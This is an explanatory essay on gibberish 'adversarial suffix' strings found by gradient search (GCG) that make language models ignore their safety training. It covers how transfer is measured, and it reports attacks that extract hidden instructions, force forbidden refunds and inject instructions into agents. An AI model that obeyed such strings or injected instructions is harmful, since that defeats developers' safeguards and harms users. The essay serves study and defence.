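# Meaningless trigger strings in language models, and whether people have anything similar

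## What the question is and what it takes to answer it

Large language models are the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers train them to refuse certain requests, such as a request for instructions on making a weapon. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) described an odd way around that training in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. After the chatbot refuses a request, the user sends the same request again, followed by a short string of word fragments, brackets and punctuation that no reader could make sense of. This time the chatbot begins by agreeing and then answers.

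A search program assembled the added text piece by piece, using a method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) and keeping whatever made the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. Zou and colleagues ran the search on small, downloadable models, then pasted the results into commercial chatbots, several of which also complied. Developers have since changed their products so that those particular strings fail, according to Science News' *AI chatbots can be tricked into misbehaving. Can scientists stop it?* But Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, generated 10,000 new strings for each of four safety-trained open models and found successes on all four, though the models were small and none of them is recent.

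The case raises the question of what these strings are and how much they can do to a model. It also raises a question about people. We can persuade, trick or frighten one another, but it is less clear whether a meaningless input could have a comparable effect on a person. Asking that question properly requires some technical concepts.

### Tokens and refusals

A language model works on tokens, units of text that are often fragments of words and that come from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, $x_1$ to $x_n$, it computes for every item in the vocabulary the probability that this item comes next, in symbols $p(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_n)$. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply of $H$ tokens is therefore a product:

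$$p(x_{n+1}, \ldots, x_{n+H} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{H} p(x_{n+i} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{n+i-1})$$

Each factor depends on everything before it, including the reply's own earlier words. Once a reply has begun with "Sure, here is", the promised content is likely to follow. Zou and colleagues used this in their method, which targets only the opening words because the rest tends to follow. The model receives a chat as a single sequence, with the developer's instructions first, then the user's message, then a marker for the start of the reply. The user controls only the middle part, but every token there, gibberish included, affects the probability of the reply's first word.

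Developers set these probabilities in stages. They first adjust the model's parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine its output, until it predicts a vast body of internet text well. The computer scientist Matt Fredrikson told Science News that a model at this stage produces plausible internet content, much of which is unsuitable. Later, in safety training, developers show the model sample conversations in which the assistant behaves as they want. They also give it awkward requests and adjust the parameters again when it gives the wrong kind of answer. This makes a refusal the most likely continuation of certain requests.

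The model keeps most of the knowledge behind an answer it refuses to give. "It's not as if you're removing the information about how to build bombs," Sameer Singh of the University of California, Irvine, told the same magazine. A trigger string therefore only has to make an answer the model can already produce more probable than the refusal, without supplying any information itself. This makes it a little less mysterious that the strings are so short.

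### Gradients and access

A vocabulary holds tens of thousands of tokens, so even a ten-token string has more variants than anyone could try. The searches get around this with gradients. The loss is a number that measures how far an output is from the one wanted. A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each quantity that feeds into the loss, showing whether a small increase in that quantity would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. In training, those quantities are the parameters. Developers compute the gradient, move every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on inputs that fool neural networks, points out that an attacker can use the same arithmetic. If the attacker keeps the parameters fixed and computes the slopes with respect to the input, the gradient shows how to alter the input so that the model goes wrong.

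Text adds a difficulty because a word can't be changed slightly, the way a pixel can be made slightly redder. To use the magazine's example, there is no word a small step from "pancake" toward "rutabaga". A model converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and gradients can be computed for those numbers, but most points in that space don't correspond to any token. The search program therefore uses the gradient to pick out promising replacement tokens, then tries them.

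All this requires the model's weights, or parameters. Someone who has them has white-box access, while a customer who can only send text and read replies has black-box access and can't compute gradients. But a string found on one model sometimes works on another, and anyone who can send text to that second model can try it.

### The precedent in images

Ten years before the work on chatbots, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported a similar failure in image classifiers, which are networks that label pictures. The researchers altered photographs of various things so slightly that a viewer can hardly see the change. In the examples they published, the network labelled every altered picture an ostrich. They named such inputs adversarial examples.

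Random changes of about the same size as tailored ones do very little. This was tested on two small networks that read handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Distortions tailored to the network averaged about 0.06 and caused an error on every image, while random noise of 0.1 caused none. The harm came from the direction of the change across hundreds of pixels at once, and a gradient gives that direction.

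Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained how changes too small to see can add up. In the simplest case, a unit multiplies each of $n$ pixel values by a weight and sums the results. An attacker moves every value by a tiny amount $\epsilon$, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. If the weights have average size $m$, the sum shifts by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of values even if $\epsilon$ stays the same. A colour picture 224 pixels square has 150,528 values, so an $\epsilon$ of 0.007 shifts the sum by more than a thousand times $m$. Real networks are more complicated than this unit, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply.

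The field's most famous figure uses that $\epsilon$ of 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The caption in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, describes an invisible change that switches a network's label from "panda" to "gibbon".

Anyone would notice a gibberish string at the end of a request, whereas the altered picture of a panda still looks untouched. In both cases, a person would call the change irrelevant, but the system's output depends on it.

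### What counts as a non-semantic trigger string

"Gibberish that works" is too loose a description to test anything against. In a strict sense, a non-semantic trigger string has to meet several separate conditions:

- It is short.
- It is fixed: the same tokens serve again and again, without rewriting.
- It has no ordinary meaning, for a human reader, that would explain its effect.
- It is reliable, producing the effect far more often than an arbitrary string of the same length would.
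- It works against training, bringing out behaviour that the developers trained the model to avoid.

The string has to be meaningless only to human readers. It might still mean something to the model, in whatever sense a model has meanings, and that has to stay open at the start.

Many inputs change a model's behaviour but fail at least one of these tests. Suppose a user says she is a toxicologist treating a patient and needs to know a lethal dose. Her argument may well change the answer, but its meaning explains why, and she will have to write another for the next request. A role-play prompt comes closer to passing. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, users got around its training by asking it to pretend to be a chatbot called DAN, which could "do anything now". Such a prompt can be reused unchanged, and it works against training, but it isn't meaningless, because any English speaker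 can see what it asks for. A typing error is short and has almost no meaning, but it has no reliable effect. It might occasionally tip a borderline answer, much as random noise occasionally spoiled an image for the weaker networks in the digit experiments, but nobody could use it to get a particular result.

The condition about training at least partly excludes one well-known case. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) reported a short nonsense string that led GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to produce racist text even when the user's words had nothing to do with race. GPT-2 had not gone through the kind of safety training that later chatbots received, so the string had no trained refusal to overcome. This result is an important precursor to the 2023 strings, but it is weaker than getting an answer from a model trained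 to refuse.

### Universality, transfer and degree of control

The basic measure in this field is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the string produces the intended behaviour. Its reliability depends on the test used to identify a success. In their work on question answering, Wallace and colleagues counted an answer only when it matched the target exactly. Ball and colleagues had another language model judge the replies and checked a sample against human judgement, finding 98.65% agreement.

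Universality is the degree to which one string works across many requests to the same model. The idea comes from research on images. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed that adding a single faint pattern to natural photographs would make a classifier mislabel most of them. Text strings vary a good deal in their universality. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) reports this variation among strings that all came from GCG, and Ball and colleagues found strings that failed on the request they were built for but worked on others.

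Transfer is the degree to which a string found on one model works on another. Ball and colleagues use "transfer" for both measures and distinguish transfer within a model from transfer between models. The strings that Zou and colleagues built on small open models succeeded in up to 84% of attempts on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but in only 2.1% on Claude. Those systems are now outdated, but the gap is still a good reason to distrust any claim that such strings transfer unless the models are named.

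Degree of control is how specific an effect the input can produce, from a slight bias to an output chosen in advance. The experiments by Wallace and colleagues cover much of this range:

- Three nonsense words placed in front of positive film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%, which amounts to a push from one label to the other.
- With a system that answers questions by picking a phrase out of a passage, the team chose the answer beforehand and put it inside the trigger. They got exactly that answer to nearly half of the "who", "when" and "where" questions.
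- With GPT-2 they could set only the kind of content. A good language model continues whatever the user typed, they reasoned, so no string will make it produce one particular sentence regardless.

### The same question about people

Could some image, sound or string of words do to a person what the gibberish does to the chatbot? It would have to make someone see, say or do something they otherwise wouldn't, without its content giving them a reason to. The measures used for machines apply to people with little change. A stimulus is universal if it works whatever the person is doing or looking at, and it transfers if it was found on one person, or on a machine, and works on somebody else. Degree of control matters most here, because evidence that a stimulus slightly biases people's guesses is not evidence that any stimulus can produce an act chosen in advance.

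Researchers raised the question almost as soon as adversarial examples had a name. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, a set of slides from a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University, asks what adversarial examples would look like for humans and suggests an online experiment to find out. Searching for them requires a number to maximize. A network produces a numerical confidence score, but for a human subject the best substitute the slides offer is "some sort of physiological measure of bogglement". Experimenters have since shown adversarial images to people without such a measure. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* suggests that we may think our own vision is immune to tiny changes only because we have never known which changes to imagine. This suspicion is hard to dismiss and is a fair reason to look, but it isn't evidence that there is anything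 to find.

The best-known fictional form of the idea is "BLIT", a short story by the British writer David Langford, published in *Interzone* in 1988. In the story, certain images kill whoever sees them, and a terrorist stencils one on walls while wearing goggles that distort his sight. In *What if ... the human brain could be hacked into?*, Langford traces the story to his reading of Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, which explains Gödel's theorem as a kind of Trojan horse that crashes the system of mathematical proof, and of much material on the imperfections of pattern-recognition software. The comparison between failures of machine and human perception is thus 25 years older than the first paper on adversarial examples. Langford adds that he hopes such images are impossible.

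His images would score very high on universality and transfer, since one stencil kills any unprotected passer-by. They would score low on degree of control, because they stop the brain, or in milder versions cause convulsions, but cannot make anybody do anything in particular. The chatbot strings have almost the opposite profile. They work on only some requests and models, but when one works, the chatbot answers the user's request.

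## How trigger strings are found, and how much control they give

Nobody is likely to find a string like this by chance. Several of the experiments below used Llama 2, a family of open models that Meta released in 2023. Its vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows $32{,}000^{20}$, or about $10^{90}$, different strings of 20 tokens. A computer testing a billion strings per second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than $10^{27}$ of them.

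Blind guessing also loses most of the information each attempt could provide, because a guesser who sees only a refusal can't tell a string that nearly worked from a hopeless one. Someone with the weights can compute the probability of any reply, including replies the model doesn't give. If a change to the string raises the probability of an agreeable reply from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the model still refuses, but a search program can detect the hundredfold improvement, keep the change and build on it.

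### What the search minimizes

Zou and colleagues put this into a formula. Let $x$ be the whole input, including the added string, and let $y_1, \ldots, y_H$ be the tokens of the target, which is the output the attacker wants. The loss is

$$L(x) = -\log p(y_1, \ldots, y_H \mid x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

The logarithm turns a product of probabilities into a sum, and the minus sign means that a more probable target has a lower loss. With natural logarithms, a target with a probability of 1% has a loss of 4.61, one with a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one with a probability of 100% has a loss of 0. The program may change only the tokens of the added string.

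Zou and colleagues' target was an opening that agrees to the request and then repeats it. A complete answer would be too narrow, because a request can be answered in many ways and each request would need a different target. The single word "Sure" would be too loose, because a string that amounted to "never mind, tell me a joke" would also make it likely.

The search can lower the loss in ways its designers didn't intend. In *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (2024), Geiping, Stein and colleagues searched for strings that would make a list of typical refusal phrases as improbable as possible. Llama 2 still refused, but in mock-Shakespearean English, without using any of the listed phrases.

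### One step of the search, with invented numbers

Suppose the program is trying to improve one token of the string, and the target is just "Sure", which currently has a probability of 0.01 and so a loss of 4.61. To keep the arithmetic small, let each embedding have two numbers instead of thousands. The current token sits at $(1, 1)$, and the gradient there is $(-2, 1)$. So the loss falls by 2 for each unit added to the first number and rises by 1 for each unit added to the second. If $e$ is the current embedding and $e'$ the embedding of a possible replacement, the estimated change in loss is

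$$(e' - e) \cdot \nabla L$$

For token A in the table below, $e' - e$ is $(1, 0)$, which gives $-2$.

| Candidate | Embedding | Estimated change | Estimated loss | Probability of "Sure" when tested | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | −2.0 | 2.61 | 0.004 | 5.52 |
| B | (1.5, 0.8) | −1.2 | 3.41 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| C | (1, 1.5) | +0.5 | 5.11 | not tested | unknown |

The program drops C, which looks likely to lower the probability of "Sure", and runs the model once with A in the string and once with B. Although A had the best estimate, it lowers the probability, while B raises it fivefold. The program therefore keeps B in the string and starts the next round from there.

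The estimate for A failed because a gradient gives the slope of the loss at only one point, and the loss can curve between that point and a replacement token. The program therefore has to test candidates before accepting them. The estimates are still useful because one gradient calculation produces an estimate for every token in the vocabulary at every position, while each test takes a separate run of the model. A 20-token string has 640,000 possible single replacements, too many to test in every round. The drawback is that the program doesn't test C, which might have been better than B.

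In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) used a program that tested 256 candidates a round for 1,000 rounds, or at most 256,000 of the $10^{90}$ possible strings. (This is James Zou, not the Andy Zou who led the work on GCG.) By their account, a search took about half an hour on one graphics processor.

### From film reviews to chatbots

Wallace and colleagues were using much of this method by 2019. They started each trigger as a repeated filler word such as "the" and replaced its words one by one, using gradients to propose replacements. They averaged the loss over batches of examples so that the trigger would work on new inputs. Longer triggers were more effective. One nonsense word in front of positive film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on them to 46%, and ten words cut it to 13%.

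They also attacked systems that judge whether one sentence follows from another. A single common English word made one such system label 99.43% of the sentences that did follow as contradictions. For GPT-2, thirty racist statements that the team wrote by hand were enough as targets.

By 2023 these methods seemed to have stopped working. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) used two newer methods to try to make chatbots produce toxic words. Chatbots are harder to attack because the software inserts a fixed marker between the user's message and the reply, so the attacker doesn't control the last tokens before the reply. With thirty tokens placed after the user's question, the better method succeeded in 84% of cases on GPT-2, but in 8% on Vicuna, an open chatbot tuned to avoid such output.

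Either Vicuna really was robust or the search was too weak to find what was there. Carlini and colleagues separated these possibilities with puzzles whose solutions they already had. After the word "Barack", GPT-2 almost always continues with "Obama", whatever came before. But if the earlier text has opened a bracket, it may close the bracket instead. The team tried up to a million random strings in front of such fragments, noted the rare continuations that turned up, and then asked the search methods to produce the same continuations. (Random guessing worked here only because the researchers took whatever it turned up. Had they fixed the output in advance, they wrote, even brute force might have failed.)

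Every puzzle had at least one solution, but the better method solved only 11.1% of them and the other solved 3.1%. Even when allowed ten times as many tokens, the better method solved only 30.6%. Its failure on Vicuna was therefore poor evidence that Vicuna was safe.

Carlini and colleagues had more success with images. Some chat models accept an image along with text, and a program can adjust the image by simply following the gradient. Starting from random noise, the researchers made all four model versions they tried produce toxic output of their choosing, with a 100% success rate. These models convert an image into embeddings and feed them to the language model much as they do with words. So embeddings that produced the toxic output did exist, but it was still unknown whether any sequence of real tokens could do the same. The researchers conjectured that a better text search would find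 one.

GCG appeared about a month later. It is much like an older method, AutoPrompt, which picks one position in the string and then looks for the best replacement there. GCG draws candidates from all positions at once and keeps the best. Zou and colleagues tested both methods by trying to make Vicuna reproduce harmful sentences exactly. AutoPrompt succeeded 25% of the time and GCG 88%, while two other methods never succeeded. When Vicuna only had to comply with a harmful request, GCG worked on 99 of 100 requests.

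To find one string that worked on many requests, the researchers added up the losses for those requests. The program started with one request and brought in another each time the current string worked on all the requests so far. The researchers built the strings they tried on commercial chatbots by adding up losses from several models in the same way.

These results confirmed the conjecture, at least for Vicuna. The rise from 8% to 99% somewhat overstates the progress, because Carlini and colleagues were trying to force toxic words into ordinary conversations, while Zou and colleagues asked for harmful content and only had to stop the model from refusing. Vicuna was also easier to manipulate than Llama 2 on every kind of text that Cherepanova and Zou later tried.

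### Making a model produce a chosen sentence

It is harder to find gibberish that makes a model write a chosen sentence word for word than gibberish that makes it begin agreeably and supply the rest itself. Wallace and colleagues had thought the harder task impossible if the string had to work whatever the user typed. Cherepanova and Zou avoided that requirement by leaving out the user's text, so the 20-token string was the entire message.

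The targets were 200 sentences each from Wikipedia articles, news headlines, corporate emails and a published set of harmful sentences. The models were the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna and Llama 2. The table shows the share of target sentences that appeared word for word in the model's output.

| Model | Wikipedia | News headlines | Emails | Harmful sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
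| Vicuna 7B | 66% | 40% | 35% | 81% |
| Vicuna 13B | 71% | 44% | 35% | 77% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40% | 29% | 20% | 55% |
| Llama 2 13B | 30% | 13% | 13% | 42% |

The search worked much better for short targets. For targets of up to 10 tokens, it succeeded 91% of the time on the smaller Vicuna and 71% on the smaller Llama 2. For targets of more than 22 tokens, those rates fell to below 20% and below 10%. Lengthening the trigger string from 20 to 30 tokens raised the success rate on Wikipedia sentences from 40% to 67% for the smaller Llama 2.

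Counting explains part of this limit. The researchers had the model always pick its most probable next token, so each string led to exactly one reply. There are 32,000 times as many 21-token sequences as 20-token ones, so 20-token strings can produce at most one in 32,000 of all 21-token openings. However, sensible English sentences make up a tiny part of those sequences, so counting alone doesn't explain why the researchers failed to elicit so many emails.

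Predictability also seems to matter. Perplexity, the exponential of a model's average loss per token, measures how unexpected a text is to the model. The search succeeded more often for the sources with low average perplexity (Wikipedia and the harmful sentences) than for headlines and emails. This compares only four sources, and Cherepanova and Zou saw no clear trend among individual sentences. But when they used random token sequences as targets, which are about as unpredictable as text can be, the search succeeded less than 3% of the time.

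The harmful sentences in the table's last column were the easiest to produce on all four models, even though Vicuna and Llama 2 had been through training meant to discourage harmful text. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that this training may not extend to inputs so unlike ordinary language. But the harmful sentences were also among the most predictable for the models, which could explain why they were easy to produce. Safety training may have had some effect, but not enough to stop trigger strings from producing these sentences.

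Another of their experiments did find an effect of training. They took a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books and searched for strings that would make it produce each of 60 statements about the books. The search succeeded for 36% of the statements, compared with 66% for the original model.

Gibberish can make a target sentence more likely than a plain request to repeat it does. When the researchers compared the two on Wikipedia sentences, the smaller Llama 2's average loss per token was 1.9 after the plain request and 0.60 after the gibberish, which correspond to typical token probabilities of about 15% and 55%. Plain requests worked better on Vicuna, perhaps because its makers had tuned it more heavily to do as users ask.

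The strings are very fragile, though. Removing or replacing a single token broke more than 70% of the ones that had worked (the paper's introduction implies more than 80%), and changing two or more broke over 90%. With Llama 2, removing the punctuation disabled 97%. Unlike plain instructions, which usually still work with a comma missing, these strings depend on an almost exact sequence of tokens, so a developer can easily disrupt them by filtering or rewriting what users send.

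### Effects other than harmful answers

Geiping and colleagues used GCG to see what else a string could make a chatbot do, working mainly with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. As a neutral first test, they politely asked the model to repeat a particular run of random digits. It refused, replying that the digits might be harmful. A string of 256 tokens made it print them every time.

Their other targets were closer to what an attacker might want:

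- **Hidden instructions.** Developers often give a chatbot instructions that users aren't supposed to see. One string made the model repeat them even though they ordered it not to, and it worked on instructions that the search had never used. The reported success rate was 90.4%.
- **A refund.** The researchers set up an imaginary car dealer's chatbot with orders never to grant refunds. A string of 64 tokens made it promise one in every trial.
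- **Endless replies.** The model's average reply grew from 128 tokens to 6,019, which would cost whoever runs it a good deal of computing time. The search had only aimed at making it say "Hello There" 24 times. Once the model had left its usual chat format, it went on producing gibberish.
- **Silence.** Strings of 16 tokens made the model end its reply at once, whatever request came before them.

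The last result qualifies what Wallace and colleagues said about GPT-2. It shows that a string can force a particular output whatever the user writes, at least when that output is a single token, in this case the one that marks the end of a reply.

Geiping and colleagues defined success as the average share of the target text that appeared in the reply, over 50 attempts. A rate of 90.4% therefore means that about nine tenths of the hidden text came out on average, not that the attack worked completely nine times in ten. Some of the strings also fall outside the strict definition of a non-semantic trigger. The ones for the refund contain broken pieces of words such as "yes" and "refund", which a human reader could connect with the result. The success rates can't show whether the meaning of these pieces contributed to the effect.

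The control had limits. Forcing a model to produce a longer run of digits required a longer trigger string, and the required length may grow faster than the length of the target, though the results were noisy. The search worked poorly when the researchers allowed it only emoji or invisible characters. It also failed to drive the model's internal values high enough to cause a numerical error, which could have spoiled other users' replies as well. Control often ended once the model had produced the target text. After being forced to swear, one model produced a request for an answer that used none of the prohibited words.

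### Which next words a short prompt can force

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, reduced the problem to a single token. They borrowed the idea of a reachable set from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs steer a system. Given some starting text $x_0$, the reachable set $R^k(x_0)$ contains every output that some added prompt of at most $k$ tokens can produce. The researchers call a model $k$-$\epsilon$ controllable on a collection of texts and targets if the share of unreachable targets is no more than $\epsilon$:

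$$\Pr\{y \notin R^k(x_0)\} \leq \epsilon$$

The researchers took fragments of Wikipedia text 8 to 32 tokens long and searched for prompts of up to 10 tokens that, when placed before a fragment, would make a chosen token the most probable continuation. For prompts of up to three tokens, they built the prompt backwards, trying every token in the vocabulary at each step. For longer prompts, they used GCG. They tested Falcon-7b, Llama-7b and Falcon-40b. None of these is a safety-trained chatbot, so the experiment measures how far a prompt can move a model's predictions, not how well it can overcome a refusal.

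When the target was the token that really came next in the article, the search succeeded at least 97% of the time on all three models. These targets were relatively easy, because the real next token is often likely already. Targets from the 75 tokens that the model ranked highest were harder, and the search succeeded on between 85% and 89% of them. For targets drawn from the whole range, from the most to the least probable, the success rate was 46%. The team ran this last test only on Falcon-7b, with 616 cases.

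Among the tokens that the search reached in Falcon-7b, those that were originally unlikely needed no more prompt tokens than likely ones. Some of the least probable tokens in the vocabulary became the most probable after four or fewer tokens were added. Together with Cherepanova and Zou's results, these findings suggest that a prompt can produce one arbitrary token about half the time, but an arbitrary sequence hardly ever, although the two studies used different models and prompt lengths.

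### What finding a string proves

All these success rates are lower bounds on how often a trigger string exists for a given model and target, because a search can miss a string that exists. The methods of early 2023 missed about nine in ten of the solutions that Carlini and colleagues knew existed. Search methods also keep improving, so a target that no program could reach in 2024 may be reachable now on the same model. *Claudini*, a paper from March 2026, reported that an AI agent had designed search algorithms that outperformed the existing ones.

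Proving that no string exists is much harder. Bhargava and colleagues did so for self-attention, the component of a language model that passes information between tokens. Suppose the existing text moves the component's output away from the desired output by an amount $d$. If $d$ is greater than $k\gamma$, no prompt of $k$ tokens can correct it. Here $\gamma$ depends on the component's weights, the existing text and the permitted size of the embeddings. The researchers left open the case of a complete model, which stacks many such components with other operations between them.

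Geiping and colleagues cite a 2023 theoretical result by Wolf and colleagues, which shows that, under certain assumptions, if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, some long enough prompt will bring it out. That prompt need not be short or meaningless, and could be a persuasive essay as easily as a line of gibberish.

Proving that a trigger string exists also doesn't show how common such strings are, or whether anyone could find one without the model's weights. A string that makes one copy of Llama 2 recite one sentence may have no effect on a different model or for a different request, and further tests are needed to find out.

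## How reliably one string works across requests and models

A trigger string can "work" in several senses. It may get a model to answer the request its makers targeted, or requests that weren't used in the search for the string. It may also work on models that weren't used in the search, or keep working after someone changes one of its characters or the text around it. A string can pass any one of these tests and fail the others.

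Success rates shrink quickly when the tests are combined. Suppose that a search finds a working string for 80% of requests, that half of the working strings also work on a new request, that a quarter of those carry over to another model, and that 30% of those survive a small edit. (The numbers are invented, though the last is close to what Cherepanova and Zou found for their strings.) The share that passes every test is

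$$0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.25 \times 0.3 = 0.03$$

The researchers could truthfully report an 80% success rate, but someone who picked one of their strings at random, mistyped it slightly and tried it with a new request on another chatbot would succeed about 3% of the time.

An attacker who can try many strings can do better. If 100 such strings each have a 3% chance of working, independently of one another, the chance that at least one works is $1 - 0.97^{100}$, or about 95%. If they all fail for the same reason, trying more of them doesn't help.

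### The dispute over transfer

The 2023 strings were alarming because they transferred from one model to another. If this held generally, anyone with one open model and a graphics processor could attack chatbots whose weights they had never seen.

In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), Meade, Patel and Reddy tested how well such strings transfer between models. They ran GCG on the same combinations of open chatbots that Zou and colleagues had used, all versions of Vicuna and Guanaco, and tried the resulting strings on 13 open models. For each combination they built three strings of 20 tokens, allowing up to 24 hours per search. They tested the strings on the same 25 harmful requests used in the search, so that only the model changed. They measured the success rate with the string minus the rate without it, to avoid counting harmful requests that a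 model would have answered anyway.

Some strings worked on three of the models, MPT-7B-Chat, Guanaco-7B and Koala-7B. On six others, the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling chatbots, the average effect was close to zero. Developers had used preference optimisation for safety only on these six. They collect judgements about which of two replies is better and adjust the model to favour the better kind. The other seven models had only gone through fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample replies.

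Building the strings on the six resistant models didn't help. Strings built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 failed on the 13-billion-parameter version, and vice versa. Two other search methods, BEAST and AutoDAN, gave similarly inconsistent results.

Meade and colleagues mostly agree with the 2023 team about the models both teams tested. When they copied the 2023 procedure, they got similar rates on Vicuna, Guanaco and MPT, and the strings also worked on GPT-3.5. They saw little transfer to GPT-4, though OpenAI may have changed that model in the meantime. The teams' conclusions differ because the open models in the 2023 experiments were unusually easy to break.

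It is less clear that preference optimisation explains the difference. Several fine-tuned models looked safe until someone searched for a string. One of them, trained to imitate Llama 2's replies, refused plainly worded harmful requests almost as reliably as the preference-optimised models. Yet after 100 steps of search, strings raised the rate of harmful answers by at least 40 percentage points on the fine-tuned models, but did not raise it on Llama 2 7B or one of the Starling models.

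But when Meade and colleagues trained the same 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same data, once by fine-tuning and once by preference optimisation, the two versions were about equally easy to break. They suspect that the model was too small, or that there was too little data, for preference optimisation to have much effect. Still, this was the only comparison in which just the method differed. The gap between the published models may be due as much to their developers' data, or to the people hired to attack them before release, as to the method.

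Strings can transfer between models, but how often they work depends on the target. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) built GCG strings on 20 open models to test a defence, and also tested the strings on the undefended models. On Mistral-7B, the strings from each of the 19 other models worked between 23% and 47% of the time. On Llama 3 8B, no other model's strings worked more than 5% of the time. The two targets also differed when the search ran on the target itself, with success rates of 77% for Mistral and 5% for Llama 3.

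### Counting successes

All these figures depend on what the researchers count as a success. Zou and colleagues used the simplest test, which counts any reply without stock refusal phrases as a success. That test would count both Llama 2's refusal in mock-Shakespearean English and a page of nonsense.

Checking for the target phrase is no better as a test, because a reply can begin by agreeing and then fail to provide what was requested. When Wertheizer and colleagues read the replies that software had flagged as harmful, they found some that opened with agreement and turned into safety advice. Others described fictional devices, and one treated "bomb" as a dressmaking term. Suppose that 60 of 100 replies begin with the target phrase, but 15 of them are garbled, 12 turn into refusals and 8 describe something imaginary. The success rate is 60% if every reply with the phrase counts, but 25%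 if those 35 replies are excluded.

Most researchers now have another language model judge the content, but these judges also make mistakes. Wertheizer and colleagues tested several on 200 harmful replies, 200 harmless ones and 100 garbled ones. WildGuard labeled 71 of the garbled replies harmful, and Llama Guard 3 missed 89 of the harmful ones. Their most accurate setup removed garbled text before judging, and was right 83.6% of the time.

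Meade and colleagues used an earlier version of Llama Guard as their judge, so they may have missed some successes. If it missed successes as often as the later version does, a true rate of 40% would have appeared as about 22%. Even an error that large couldn't make widespread success look like the near-zero rates they found.

Errors in judging replies matter more when successes are rare. After checking replies by hand, Wertheizer and colleagues lowered the combined success rate for transferred strings and strings made on the model itself from 36.58% to 36.02% on Mistral, but from 4.75% to 2.87% on Vicuna. A disagreement over whether a rate is 1% or 3% may therefore come from how the replies were judged.

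Researchers also choose whether to report the average success rate across strings or the rate of the best string. When Meade and colleagues repeated the 2023 experiment, they reported the best of three strings for each model, while their main results are averages. If three strings work on 60%, 10% and 5% of requests, the average is 25% and the best is 60%. The best rate is more relevant when an attacker can test strings on the target and keep the best one, and the average when the attacker has only one try.

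The success rate on Vicuna can vary widely with such choices and with the search settings. GCG worked on 99 of 100 requests to Vicuna in the 2023 paper. In *AnchorRep*, strings built on Vicuna by the same method worked 5% of the time in one table and 17% in another. In a third set of runs, the defence lowered the rate by 32 percentage points, so it must have been at least 32% before.

### Agents and commercial models

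Success is easier to check when the model acts. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as an email account or a bank account, that carries out tasks for a user. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, hid instructions in the emails and documents that an agent read. After each run, a program checked whether the agent had followed them, for example by sending an email or moving money.

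This strictness mattered for one of their attacks, where a language model scored each attempt from the agent's first response. When the agent ran on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, it carried out the action in only 52.3% of the attempts that the scorer counted as successes.

The researchers used GCG to find 15 tokens of gibberish to put before a plainly worded instruction and 15 to put after it. They built these strings on Qwen3-4B, some for a single task and some for many tasks at once, then tried them unchanged on seven other models.

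| Model running the agent | Strings built for one task | Strings built for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (where the search ran) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

The strings kept much of their effect within the Qwen family but lost nearly all of it on other models. Newer versions of the commercial models in the table have since come out, and the pattern may not hold for them.

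The figures within the family are somewhat inflated because Hofer and colleagues tested only strings that had already worked on Qwen3-4B. Across all 80 combinations of tasks in the main experiment, GCG strings built for one task succeeded 23.0% of the time on that model, compared with 61.3% for the selected strings. The success rate on Qwen3-32B was about 40% of the rate on Qwen3-4B. If the same proportion held for unselected strings, they would work on Qwen3-32B about 9% of the time.

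The instruction between the two runs of gibberish may also account for some of the success. A direct instruction alone worked about 25% of the time in tasks set in a messaging program and about 20% in banking tasks, but almost never in the other two settings. Meade and colleagues subtracted this kind of baseline, while the transfer rates in the table include it.

A string can also fail because its characters split into different tokens when the surrounding text changes or when another model uses a different vocabulary. The model then no longer receives the token sequence that the search found. Hofer and colleagues discarded any candidate whose tokens changed when converted to text and back. This protects a string on the model it was found on, but not on a model that splits text differently.

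### New requests and new tasks

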